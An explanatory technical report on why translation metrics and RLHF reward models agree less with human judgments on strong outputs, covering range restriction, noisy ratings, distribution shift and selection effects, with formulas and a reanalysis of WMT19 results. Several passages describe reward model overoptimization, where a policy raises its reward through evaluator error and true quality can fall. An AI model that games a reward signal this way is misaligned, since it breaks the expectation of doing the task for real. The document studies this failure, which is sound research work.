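# Why automatic evaluators become less reliable on outputs better than those they were trained on

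## What automatic evaluators do and how they are checked

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores generated text in place of a person. The program that wrote the text, such as a machine translation system or a chatbot, is the generator. Developers rely on evaluators because human judgment is slow and expensive. A team that revises its translation system every week cannot pay translators to grade each version, and training a language model by trial and error requires far more graded answers than people could supply.

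Automatic evaluators are used as metrics, which measure a generator or compare several, and as reward models, which supply the score that a generator learns to raise during training. Researchers have reported problems with both. A metric may agree well with people across a mix of good and bad translation systems but much less when every system is good. A reward model may lose accuracy as the language model trained against it starts to write text unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. In either case, the evaluator might be making larger errors on the better text, or its errors might be the same size but matter more because the outputs are so close in quality that a small error changes their order.

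### Trained metrics

Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. BLEU compares sequences of words, and chrF compares sequences of characters. Trained metrics are statistical models that developers fit to people's ratings of past translations.

Much of that data comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers collect the output of competing systems and have people rate it. WMT also runs a yearly contest for automatic evaluators. The current edition emphasises systems that judge a translation in context (WMT, 2026).

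The human ratings take several forms. In a direct assessment, the rater places a translation on a continuous scale, usually from 0 to 100. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained annotators mark each error and its severity, and each error lowers the score, typically by 1 point if it is minor and 5 if it is major. Two minor errors and one major error therefore give a score of −7, and a translation without errors gets 0, the highest possible score. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used a hybrid for 14 of their 16 language pairs, in which the annotator marks the errors and then sets a slider between 0 and 100, with guidance that 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good".

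COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), the trained metric that matters most for the rest of this report, takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation as input. A multilingual language model, already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. The program multiplies the translation's vector element by element with the source's and with the reference's, and takes the absolute differences between the same pairs. It joins these products and differences to the translation and reference vectors, and a small neural network turns the result into a single score. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise the average of (predicted score − human score)².

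The prediction that minimises that squared error is the average rating people gave to translations with similar features. This average is a reasonable estimate for a translation that resembles the training data. When a translation does not resemble it, training does not constrain the score, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

It therefore helps to know what data a metric was trained on. The name COMET-22 refers both to an ensemble of models that Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) entered in that year's WMT contest and to a single model, wmt22-comet-da, which WMT used as a baseline in 2025. The translation company Unbabel built the single model on XLM-R, a multilingual model, and it returns scores between 0 and 1. According to Lavie and colleagues, its training data consist of WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and MLQE-PE, a multilingual corpus of machine translations with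 human quality scores and corrections. The *COMET-22* paper instead gives 2017 to 2020 for its direct assessments. By either account, the WMT ratings cover systems from 2020 or earlier, whereas the organisers designed the 2025 contest around the output of large language models.

### Reward models and RLHF

A reward model usually starts from comparisons. Each training item has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, describe the common design as a classifier based on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b for the prompt x:

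P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the person really made. If a was the preferred answer:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. When it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would not change the loss. A reward of 3.1 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike an MQM score of −7, which an annotator can trace back to particular errors.

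Two other designs are called reward models. A generative reward model is a general language model that a developer prompts to choose the better answer. An implicit reward model results from training the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate scoring model.

The best-known use of a reward model is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers sample answers from a language model that already follows instructions, ask people to choose between them and fit a reward model to the choices. Then they let the language model, now called the policy, answer new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. Most versions subtract a penalty for straying, so that the policy maximises the average of

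r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where y is the policy's answer, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes training the reward model and the policy at the same time, with a user giving feedback as the policy changes. Many later projects have trained the reward model once and kept it fixed. Its training pairs then contain an earlier policy's outputs, and each step of successful training moves the current policy's outputs further from them.

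### Measures of agreement

Researchers check an evaluator by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores fall on a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of outputs that the evaluator puts in the same order as the human ratings, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order. Without ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus one.

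These measures can give very different results for the same evaluator. The four invented translations below each have a human rating and scores from two invented evaluators, P and Q.

| | Human rating | Evaluator P | Evaluator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation A | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Translation B | 88 | 86 | 81 |
| Translation C | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| Translation D | 92 | 84 | 99 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.997 | 0.44 |
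| Spearman correlation | | 0.2 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | | 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 50% | 100% |

P has an almost perfect Pearson correlation because it scores the terrible translation, A, far below the others, but it ranks the three good translations in reverse order. Q ranks all four correctly but scores A only slightly below two of the good ones. P is therefore the better choice for filtering out bad translations, but not for picking the best of B, C and D. Removing A from the comparison changes P's Pearson correlation from 0.997 to −1, even though P's scores stay the same. This is an extreme case of range restriction.

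Tau also depends on which pairs are counted. In the WMT contests up to 2019, the organisers turned direct assessments into rankings and discarded any pair whose ratings differed by 25 points or less, as Rei and colleagues explain in the 2020 COMET paper. In the invented data, that rule keeps only the three pairs that include A. P gets all three right, so its tau rises from 0 to 1.

Agreement between an evaluator and human raters can be measured on segments or on systems. Segment-level agreement is the extent to which the evaluator orders individual translations, usually a sentence or a paragraph long, as people do. System-level agreement is the extent to which the evaluator and the raters agree on which system is better, based on each system's average score over all its segments. Averaging removes much of the noise. If an evaluator's errors on single segments are independent and typically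 around 10 points, the error in an average over 400 segments is about half a point. Averaging does not reduce an error that runs in the same direction through all of one system's output, such as extra credit for a certain style.

An evaluator can therefore do well at one level and poorly at the other, as the 2025 contest clearly showed. Lavie and colleagues scored agreement on systems with soft pairwise accuracy, which adjusts pairwise accuracy for how certain each difference is. For segments, they used an accuracy measure that compares translations of the same source and allows for ties. Claude 4, a language model that the organisers prompted to rate translations, scored 0.833 on systems (second rank group) but only 0.352 on segments (31st group). The old overlap metric chrF scored 0.789 on systems (fourth group) and 0.554 on segments (second group). The organisers found it surprising that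 such simple metrics did so well and left this largely unexplained, though they noted that they had chosen unusually difficult and long source texts that year.

Reward model benchmarks mostly report pairwise accuracy on two answers to one prompt, which in WMT's terms is a segment-level measure.

### How alike the two kinds of evaluator are

Metrics and reward models take the same kind of input, return the same kind of output and learn from the same kind of human judgment. In the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) therefore argues that the two research communities should learn from each other but mostly do not. He supports this with a survey, a citation count and two small experiments.

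To count citations within and between the two fields, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. He then searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for "metric" to identify metric papers, and for "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" to identify reward model papers. Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other. Reward model papers gave almost 40% of their citations to their own field, and metric papers gave 15 to 20%. Keyword searches are imprecise, especially for two fields that Gehrmann says use different words for the same things, but the gap is wide enough that some separation is hard to doubt.

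The first experiment tested a metric on a reward model benchmark. Gureja and colleagues had included a translation test in M-RewardBench, built from WMT texts of 2020 and 2021, each with five translations that people had rated from 1 to 6. For the hard part, they set aside the best and worst translations and drew a pair from the other three. On these pairs, Gehrmann compared CometKiwi with GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and Aya Expanse 32B, an open model from Cohere. CometKiwi is a 2022 relative of COMET that works without a reference and has 550 million parameters, which is small by language model standards. The last row below, which Gehrmann did not include, adds a conventional classifier-based reward model from the benchmark's own results. The figures are the percentage of pairs put in the right order, and guessing would give 50.

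| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |
| Eurus RM 7B | 59 | 61 | 74 | 82 |

These results support a weaker conclusion than Gehrmann's, which is that the metric succeeded and has the best results on text in languages other than English. CometKiwi leads in only one of the four directions, and it averages 68 over all four, against 72 for GPT-4o. Its lead is in English to Chinese, where it scores 86 and Gureja and colleagues list two other models at 85. Each direction has only 100 pairs, so a score of 86 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The largest gap in the table is in Chinese to English, where CometKiwi scores 18 points below GPT-4o. Still, this small, old model averages within a point of a dedicated reward model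 with more than ten times its parameters.

In this benchmark, the "hard" pairs are translations with similar ratings. The gap in quality makes a large difference to accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, got 95% of the easy English to German pairs right and 66% of the hard ones. The hard pairs come from the middle of each group of five, so the test does not measure how well any of these evaluators would do on excellent translations.

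Gehrmann's second experiment instead used prompted language models for a task normally done by metrics, deciding whether an article supports a summary of it. On 7,793 examples, a model trained for this task reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, and none of the prompted models exceeded 0.50. The trained model had the advantage of training data from the same collection, and Gehrmann allows that quirks in the annotations may account for part of the difference.

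The paper also describes limits to its analogy between metrics and reward models. A metric tends to measure a narrow quality with a definition that different organisations can share, whereas a reward model has to score many tasks at once. Its scores also reflect company policy, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse, so reward models from different developers may not be comparable. Gehrmann also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that neither kind of evaluator can replace the other.

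A metric used to measure quality can also become a target for optimisation. In 2018, Leike and colleagues listed BLEU among measures that give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. Some translation systems now generate many candidates and use a metric to choose among them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), by the organisers of the WMT translation contest, warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems and said that the human ranking would supersede it.

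### Two claims

A metric's agreement with people falls when the test is narrowed from systems of mixed quality to only the strongest of them. This was a finding of the 2019 WMT contest, and Rei and colleagues designed COMET partly in response to it.

The claim about reward models is that their on-policy accuracy falls as training moves a policy's outputs away from the text in the preference data, which is an example of distribution shift. On-policy accuracy is how often a reward model picks the better of two outputs sampled from the policy being trained, and off-policy accuracy is the same measure for outputs from other sources.

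A translation system can become strong without its developers ever consulting the metric that later scores it, but a policy changes because of the reward model's scores. This difference could matter. Agreement on strong systems can also drop with no change in the metric's errors, as it did for evaluator P when translation A was left out. Agreement could drop for the same reason with a reward model, if two samples from a late policy are closer in quality than the pairs people labelled. It could also drop because the reward model is less accurate on the new text. Evidence for one of these explanations in translation does not settle which is true of reward models.

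## Four reasons agreement with people can fall

At least four mechanisms can lower an evaluator's agreement with people. Range restriction and noisy human ratings lower it even when the evaluator's errors don't change. Distribution shift makes the errors larger. The selection effect fills the test with outputs the evaluator happens to overrate. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and simple formulas show how much each could lower agreement.

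### Range restriction

Suppose that an evaluator's score equals an output's true quality plus an error, and that the errors average zero and are as large on good outputs as on bad ones. Let s be the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size. Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality, a measure of how widely the outputs differ. The correlation between score and quality is then

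r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 4.84 points. The correlation r is then 0.90. If removing the weaker outputs reduces the standard deviation of quality to 5 points, the correlation drops to 5 / √(5² + 4.84²), or 0.72, even though every remaining output keeps its old score. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 2.5 points, the correlation is 0.46.

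Researchers usually know r but not s. Solving the formula for s and applying the result to the narrower group gives

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the new spread of quality divided by the old one, so that u is 0.5 and 0.25 in the two cases above. An evaluator that starts at 0.70 drops to 0.44 at half the spread and to 0.24 at a quarter. Weaker metrics therefore lose a larger share of their correlation than strong ones, which can look like a special weakness on good translations.

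Psychologists developed this formula for hiring and admission tests, building on work that Karl Pearson published in 1903. An employer can observe job performance only among the applicants it hired, who differ less than the full pool did. *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) sets out the formula's two assumptions: the line that relates one variable to the other has the same slope in both groups, and the scatter around the line is equally large. For an evaluator, these assumptions mean that it is no worse on strong outputs. The formula therefore gives the correlation to expect if the evaluator has not changed, and only a correlation well below that needs another explanation.

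The formula works reasonably well on real data. The online textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses the scores of 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The two scores correlate at 0.66 across the whole group. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is 0.51 times as large, and the correlation is 0.43, compared with the 0.41 that the formula predicts.

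*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the candidates already admitted through it. His warning applies only partly to metrics. A low correlation among strong systems does not show that a metric is bad at telling strong systems from weak ones. But a team choosing between two strong systems needs the order within that group, so the low correlation is the relevant figure.

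Tests on the strongest systems also tend to include very few of them. If metric scores and human ratings are independent and normally distributed, a sample of four systems is equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) suggest that low correlations among top systems could be explained by both the small samples and how close the systems are in quality. In the extreme case, the systems' human ratings do not differ by a statistically significant amount, so whether a metric agrees with them is a matter of chance.

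Range restriction affects pairs in the same way. Take two outputs whose true quality differs by a gap g, and let the evaluator's errors be independent and normally distributed. The difference between the two scores averages g and has a standard deviation of √2 · s, because both scores contain an error. The evaluator picks the better output with probability

accuracy = Φ(g / (√2 · s))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At a gap of three times s, accuracy is 98%. When the gap equals s it is 76%, and at a quarter of s it is 57%, which is little better than guessing.

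The formula can also be used to estimate the quality gap from the rate of agreement. GPT-4 Turbo's 95% on the easy English to German pairs of M-RewardBench and its 66% on the hard ones correspond to gaps of roughly 2.3s and 0.6s. If the easy pairs differed about four times as much in quality as the hard pairs, that could explain the whole drop without any change in the size of the model's errors.

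### Noisy human ratings

So far the comparison has been with true quality, but researchers only have ratings, and two raters often disagree about the same translation. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = σ² / (σ² + n²)

where n is the standard deviation of the noise in the ratings. Noise widens the spread of the ratings without bringing them any closer to the evaluator's scores. If the noise is unrelated to the evaluator's errors, the result is a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

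observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability depends on the outputs as well as the raters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and true quality has a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100 / 125, or 0.80. If the same people rate outputs whose quality has a standard deviation of 5, reliability falls to 25 / 50, or 0.50. The raters are as careful as before, but the outputs differ less in quality. The table adds this loss of reliability to the range restriction in the earlier example.

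| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation with true quality | Reliability of the ratings | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 points | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2.5 points | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The observed correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.21 although neither the evaluator nor the raters have become any worse.

Hunter and colleagues report that, across 425 studies by the U.S. Employment Service, an aptitude test had a reliability of 0.81 among job applicants. They calculate that its reliability was only 0.57 among the people hired. Test scores among those hired were spread 67% as widely as among applicants, while true ability was spread an estimated 56% as widely. The two percentages differ because hiring narrows the spread of ability but doesn't reduce the random error in a test that wasn't used to decide whom to hire. For the same reason,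 a researcher who calculates u from human ratings will usually underestimate how closely matched the strong systems are.

Statistical corrections can undo both effects. In an example from *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017), a hiring test correlates at 0.30 with ratings of job performance among people whose test scores are half as spread out as those of all applicants. Correcting for the spread raises the estimate to 0.53, and also allowing for a rating reliability of 0.60 raises it to 0.64. The reliability has to come from the same group as the correlation it corrects. In this example it would be 0.69 among all applicants, and using that figure for the people hired would make the correction too small. Brown, Oswald and Converse also warn that a corrected correlation has a larger standard error, which matters a great deal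 for a contest with a dozen systems.

Using the same noisy ratings to decide which outputs are strong can also make quality and noise negatively correlated among the outputs that are kept. The organisers of the 2019 WMT contest selected systems this way when they sorted them by direct assessment and recalculated the correlations for the best few. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, true quality and noise each have a variance of 50, so the ratings have a variance of 100. Keeping the half with the highest ratings reduces the variance of the ratings to 36. The difference between quality and noise is unrelated to the ratings, so its variance stays at 100. Quality and noise must therefore each have a variance of 34, and their covariance must be −16, which gives a correlation of −0.47.

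An output can be rated in the top half because it is good or because its raters were generous. Within that half, the less good outputs tend to be the ones with generous raters. An evaluator that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with the ratings at 0.71 in the full group, but only at 0.51 in the top half. Researchers can avoid this by selecting the strong outputs with one set of ratings and testing the evaluator against another.

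Noise also limits agreement on pairs. If an evaluator picks the truly better output with probability a, a rater does so with probability h, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability ah + (1 − a)(1 − h). An evaluator and a rater who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs. If the rater is right only 70% of the time, they agree on 66%. Even a perfect evaluator would agree with this rater on only 70% of pairs.

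### Distribution shift

The evaluator's errors can also grow because the outputs are unlike those it learned from. Let x be some feature of an answer, such as its length, and suppose that the answer's true quality is 2x − x². Quality rises until x reaches 1 and then declines, as it might when an answer first gains useful detail and then padding. A developer collects rated answers spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 0.8 and fits a straight line to them by least squares. The result is

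score = 1.2x + 0.107

The evaluator works well for x between 0 and 0.8. Its score is always within 0.11 of true quality, and it ranks every pair correctly because score and quality both rise with x. For x between 1 and 2, the score still rises but quality falls, so the evaluator ranks every pair incorrectly.

| x | True quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.07 | +0.11 |
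| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.31 | +0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.91 | +1.16 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 2.51 | +2.51 |

The answers at 0.5 and 1.5 are equally good, but the error at 1.5 is more than twenty times as large. The error depends on how unfamiliar an answer is, and better answers are not always less familiar. For example, a weak translation system could produce text that differs more from the metric's training data than a strong system's text does.

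More ratings of the same kind would not help, since the slope would still be 1.2 with a million answers between 0 and 0.8. The evaluator is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches true quality everywhere, because it is a straight line and true quality follows a curve that rises and then falls. For answers between 1 and 2, the best line is −x + 2.17, which orders every pair there correctly but every pair between 0 and 0.8 wrongly.

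Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general form of this argument for reward models. Write L_old(θ) for the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the policy that supplied the training data, and L_new(θ) for its average loss on pairs from the current policy. Let θ_old be the parameters with the lowest L_old, and θ_new those with the lowest L_new. As the training data grow without limit, ordinary training approaches the loss of θ_old on the old policy's answers. But θ_new has by definition the lowest loss on the new policy's answers, so

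L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

The two sides are typically equal only before the policy starts to change. In statistical terms, the reward model is an inconsistent estimate, meaning it does not converge on the right answer however much data a developer collects. The direction in which it pushes the policy is then generally inconsistent too, so the policy may not reach the best one available even with unlimited preference data and training.

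The argument depends on misspecification. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model generally cannot represent people's true preferences exactly. If it could, one set of parameters could be best for both policies, and enough data would find it. In the example above, a developer who fitted a quadratic curve instead of a line would recover true quality exactly from three noiseless ratings.

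The example is harsher than the paper's setting in one respect, because the developer never sees an answer above 0.8. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so unlimited data from the old policy would eventually include everything the new one could write. The paper's correction method relies on this when it gives more weight to old answers that the new policy is likely to produce. But with a realistic amount of data, an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance will be missing, and even a very flexible reward model has to extrapolate.

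The inequality compares two reward models on the same text, so it does not show that the old reward model does worse on the new policy's answers than on the old ones. If the new pairs were easier, the old reward model could do better on them and still do worse than a reward model fitted to the new answers. The inequality also concerns loss, which can be higher because a reward model is overconfident, even if it orders just as many pairs correctly.

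For a finite dataset, the paper gives an upper limit on how much worse ordinary training can be than training corrected for the shift. The limit is the sum of two terms, where θ̂ stands for the parameters that ordinary training finds:

[L_new(θ̂) − L_old(θ̂)] + [L_old(θ_new) − L_new(θ_new)]

Neither term necessarily shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. According to the paper, both are positive whenever the policies differ, but the definitions only guarantee that their sum is not negative with unlimited data. Also, the actual loss may be small even if its upper bound is above zero. The mathematics therefore shows that distribution shift can cause a loss that more data won't remove, but experiments are needed to measure it.

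Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small simulation. Each answer is a point on a square, and the true reward is a function of that point with many peaks and valleys. The reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, too few to reproduce such a surface. It learns from points that the starting policy chose, which were scattered around the centre. As training moves the policy away from these points, the reward model's on-policy accuracy quickly declines, and the true reward first rises and then falls. They designed the example so that this failure could occur, but they measured the same kind of accuracy that researchers measure for real reward models.

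### The selection effect

An evaluator can overestimate quality even on familiar text if someone uses its scores to choose the outputs. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A system writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 16 normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's expected score is about 2.5.

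Its expected quality is lower. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the relation

expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half and the winner's expected quality is about 1.25. The other half of its apparent advantage is error that happened to raise its score. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers instead raises the expected score to about 4.6. The expected overestimate grows to about 2.3, but expected quality also rises to about 2.3.

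Gao and colleagues point out that if this mechanism acts alone, true quality must always rise with the score. In their experiments, quality sometimes fell as the score rose, so they concluded that the errors must be distributed differently or that something else was happening. Their formula is exact when quality and errors are both normally distributed, and approximately true when quality is normally distributed and the errors stay within narrow limits. It does not cover errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. With such errors, the highest scores could be almost entirely due to luck.

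The selection effect can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a rival writes only one answer per prompt, with an average quality of 1.5, while the system that chose among 16 answers has an average quality of 1.25. The evaluator gives the rival an average score of 1.5 and the other system 2.5. Averaging over more prompts does not correct this bias, which the organisers of the 2025 WMT contest warned about in their automatic ranking.

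When two outputs are both winners, the average overestimate is the same for each and cancels out, but the evaluator still ranks them less accurately than ordinary answers. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all the answers but about 0.48 among the winners. For a pair that differs by 1 in true quality, accuracy falls from 76% to roughly 68%. Every winner has a high score, so a winner of lower quality probably had a larger error in its favor, which offsets part of the real difference in quality.

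Reinforcement learning does not have to cause the same loss. The policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β, multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If quality and errors are independent and normal, this raises the average of both but leaves their spreads unchanged and keeps them independent. With β = 1 in the example, the average score rises to 2 and average quality to 1, so half of the gain is again error. But the evaluator orders two samples from the new policy as accurately as two from the old one. Real training only approximates this policy, and real errors need not be normal. Still, in this simple case, the selection effect alone does not explain a drop in a reward model's on-policy accuracy.

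### The matched-gap test

Range restriction lowers agreement only by narrowing the quality gap between outputs, so researchers can test for it by holding the gap constant. A matched-gap test compares the evaluator's accuracy on pairs of weak outputs with its accuracy on pairs of strong outputs, where the two outputs in every pair differ by the same amount in human-rated quality. In the first example, where the errors had a standard deviation of 4.84 points, the evaluator correctly orders 93% of pairs that differ by 10 points, whether the outputs are weak or strong. If its errors were twice as large on strong outputs, it would correctly order only 77% of the strong pairs.

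Noisy ratings can make the test misleading because people choose the pairs by rated gap, and part of that gap is noise. On average, the true gap is the rated gap times the reliability of the ratings. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among the weaker outputs and 5 among the strong ones, with the same rating noise as before. A rated gap of 10 points then corresponds to an average true gap of 8 for the weaker outputs and 5 for the strong ones. The evaluator agrees with the ratings on 80% of the weaker pairs and 72% of the strong pairs, although its errors are equally large on both. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting more ratings for each output or by comparing groups with a similar spread.

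The test also assumes that a 10-point gap represents the same difference in quality at the top of the rating scale as at the bottom. If raters give good translations similar scores, pairs with the same rating gap may differ in quality by different amounts.

| Mechanism | Correlation with people | Accuracy in a matched-gap test | Direction of the evaluator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | Falls by the amount the formula gives | No change | No preferred direction |
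| Noisy human ratings | Falls further, even for a perfect evaluator | No change if true gaps match, but can appear to fall if only rated gaps match | No preferred direction |
| Distribution shift | Usually falls and can become negative | Usually falls on unfamiliar outputs | Either direction, often the same for similar outputs |
| Selection effect | Falls among best-of-n winners, but need not fall for an RLHF policy | Falls among best-of-n winners, but need not fall for an RLHF policy | Upwards |

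All four mechanisms can lower the correlation, so a weaker correlation on strong outputs is not enough to identify which one is responsible. If a study also reports the spread of quality and the reliability of the ratings, readers can calculate how much of the drop would come from range restriction and noise.

A matched-gap test narrows down the causes further if the evaluator had no part in choosing the outputs, a condition that is easier to meet for metrics than for reward models. Lower accuracy at the same true gap then suggests distribution shift or some other increase in the evaluator's errors. When a reward model is tested on the policy it trained, distribution shift and selection occur together, so the test can't separate their effects.

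One way to tell these reasons apart is to train a second reward model of the same design on fresh human judgments of the current policy's answers, then test both models on further answers from that policy. If the new model is clearly more accurate, distribution shift had made the old one less accurate. If both are equally inaccurate, the answers may be too similar, the judgments may be too noisy, or the design may be unable to capture what makes one answer better than another.

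The direction of the errors provides further evidence, but it is harder to measure for a reward model than for a metric such as COMET, because a single reward has no meaning by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore set the starting policy's average reward to zero and measure the change from there. If researchers also put quality on a comparable scale, they can check whether the reward has risen more than quality has. Pairwise accuracy alone cannot show this, because it depends only on the order of the rewards.

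## Ranking strong translation systems

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a metric's agreement with people depends on which translation systems are compared. It used human ratings of 233 systems in 18 language pairs, and scores from 24 metrics submitted to the contest and 11 baselines such as BLEU. Each system's human score was its average direct assessment, adjusted for differences between raters. With all systems included, the best metrics had Pearson correlations with the human scores above 0.95 in several language pairs.

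The organisers then sorted the systems in each language pair by human score and recalculated the correlations as they removed the weakest systems, until only the top four remained. The correlations of the baseline metrics fell towards zero or became negative in seven language pairs: German to English, German to French, English to German, English to Kazakh, Lithuanian to English, Russian to English and Chinese to English. The correlations of most submitted metrics declined in the same way.

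For English to German, sacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, had a correlation of 0.969 with human ratings across all 22 systems. Among the top 10 systems the correlation was below 0.5, and among the top six and the top four it was negative. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

Removing the weakest systems can't show whether the metrics made larger errors on better translations, because it also narrows the range of quality, which lowers the correlation even if the errors stay the same size. By the formula for this effect, called range restriction, a correlation of 0.969 falls to 0.5 if the spread of quality shrinks to 15% of its original size. That is a large reduction, but the first English to German system removed was far worse than all the others.

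The formula never turns a positive correlation negative, but a small sample can produce a negative correlation by chance. If the true correlation among strong systems were 0.5, a random sample of four would still show a negative one about one time in five.

The decline was also far from universal. Ma and colleagues found no strong decline for English to Czech, English to Gujarati, English to Russian or Kazakh to English. For English to Chinese, agreement rose as they removed the weaker systems. A few metrics that work without a reference translation also improved in language pairs where other metrics got worse.

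### Rolling windows and outliers

Mathur and colleagues reanalysed the same data and first checked whether the decline occurred where translation was best. The top systems were close to human quality in four language pairs. Among those systems, the metrics' agreement with human judgements fell for German to English and English to German, stayed level for English to Russian and rose for English to Chinese. Agreement also fell among the top systems for English to Kazakh, where even the best were far from human quality.

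They then replaced the shrinking group with a rolling window of four or eight systems. For German to English, which had 16 systems, a window of four starts with the systems ranked 13th to 16th, then covers 12th to 15th, and ends with the top four. Every correlation therefore comes from the same number of systems. If metrics were less reliable on better systems, the correlations should fall as the window moves up.

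They found no consistent trend of this kind in any language pair. In windows of four systems, the correlations mostly varied erratically. For German to English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but their correlation was −1 on the top four. These two windows share three systems, so exchanging a single system reversed the result. ESIM, a trained metric, moved in the opposite direction. Windows of eight gave steadier correlations, but these did not depend consistently on system quality either.

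Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few for this method to show whether metrics become less reliable as quality rises. If 12 systems give a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.94. With six systems, it runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. A researcher who split the 12 systems into a strong half and a weak half could therefore find very different correlations in the two halves even if the metric worked equally well on both.

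So the reanalysis removes much of the evidence for a decline, but it doesn't show that there was none. The rolling windows hold only the number of systems constant, but the systems in one window may be much closer in quality than those in another.

The second half of the paper deals with outliers, systems much better or worse than the rest. To find them, Mathur and colleagues calculated the median human score in each language pair and a measure of spread called the median absolute deviation:

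MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

where s stands for the systems' human scores. They removed any system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. A terrible system shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which can hide the very outlier a researcher is looking for, but it barely affects these medians. They ignored the metric scores at this step, because a system that a metric badly misjudges is useful evidence about the metric.

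English to German had two outliers among its 22 systems. In repeated random samples of ten systems, every metric tested had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system. The table gives the correlations with and without both outliers. The last column, calculated here from the range restriction formula, shows how far the spread of quality would have to shrink to produce each drop in correlation.

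| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Remaining spread that would explain the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 35% |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 39% |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 38% |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 36% |
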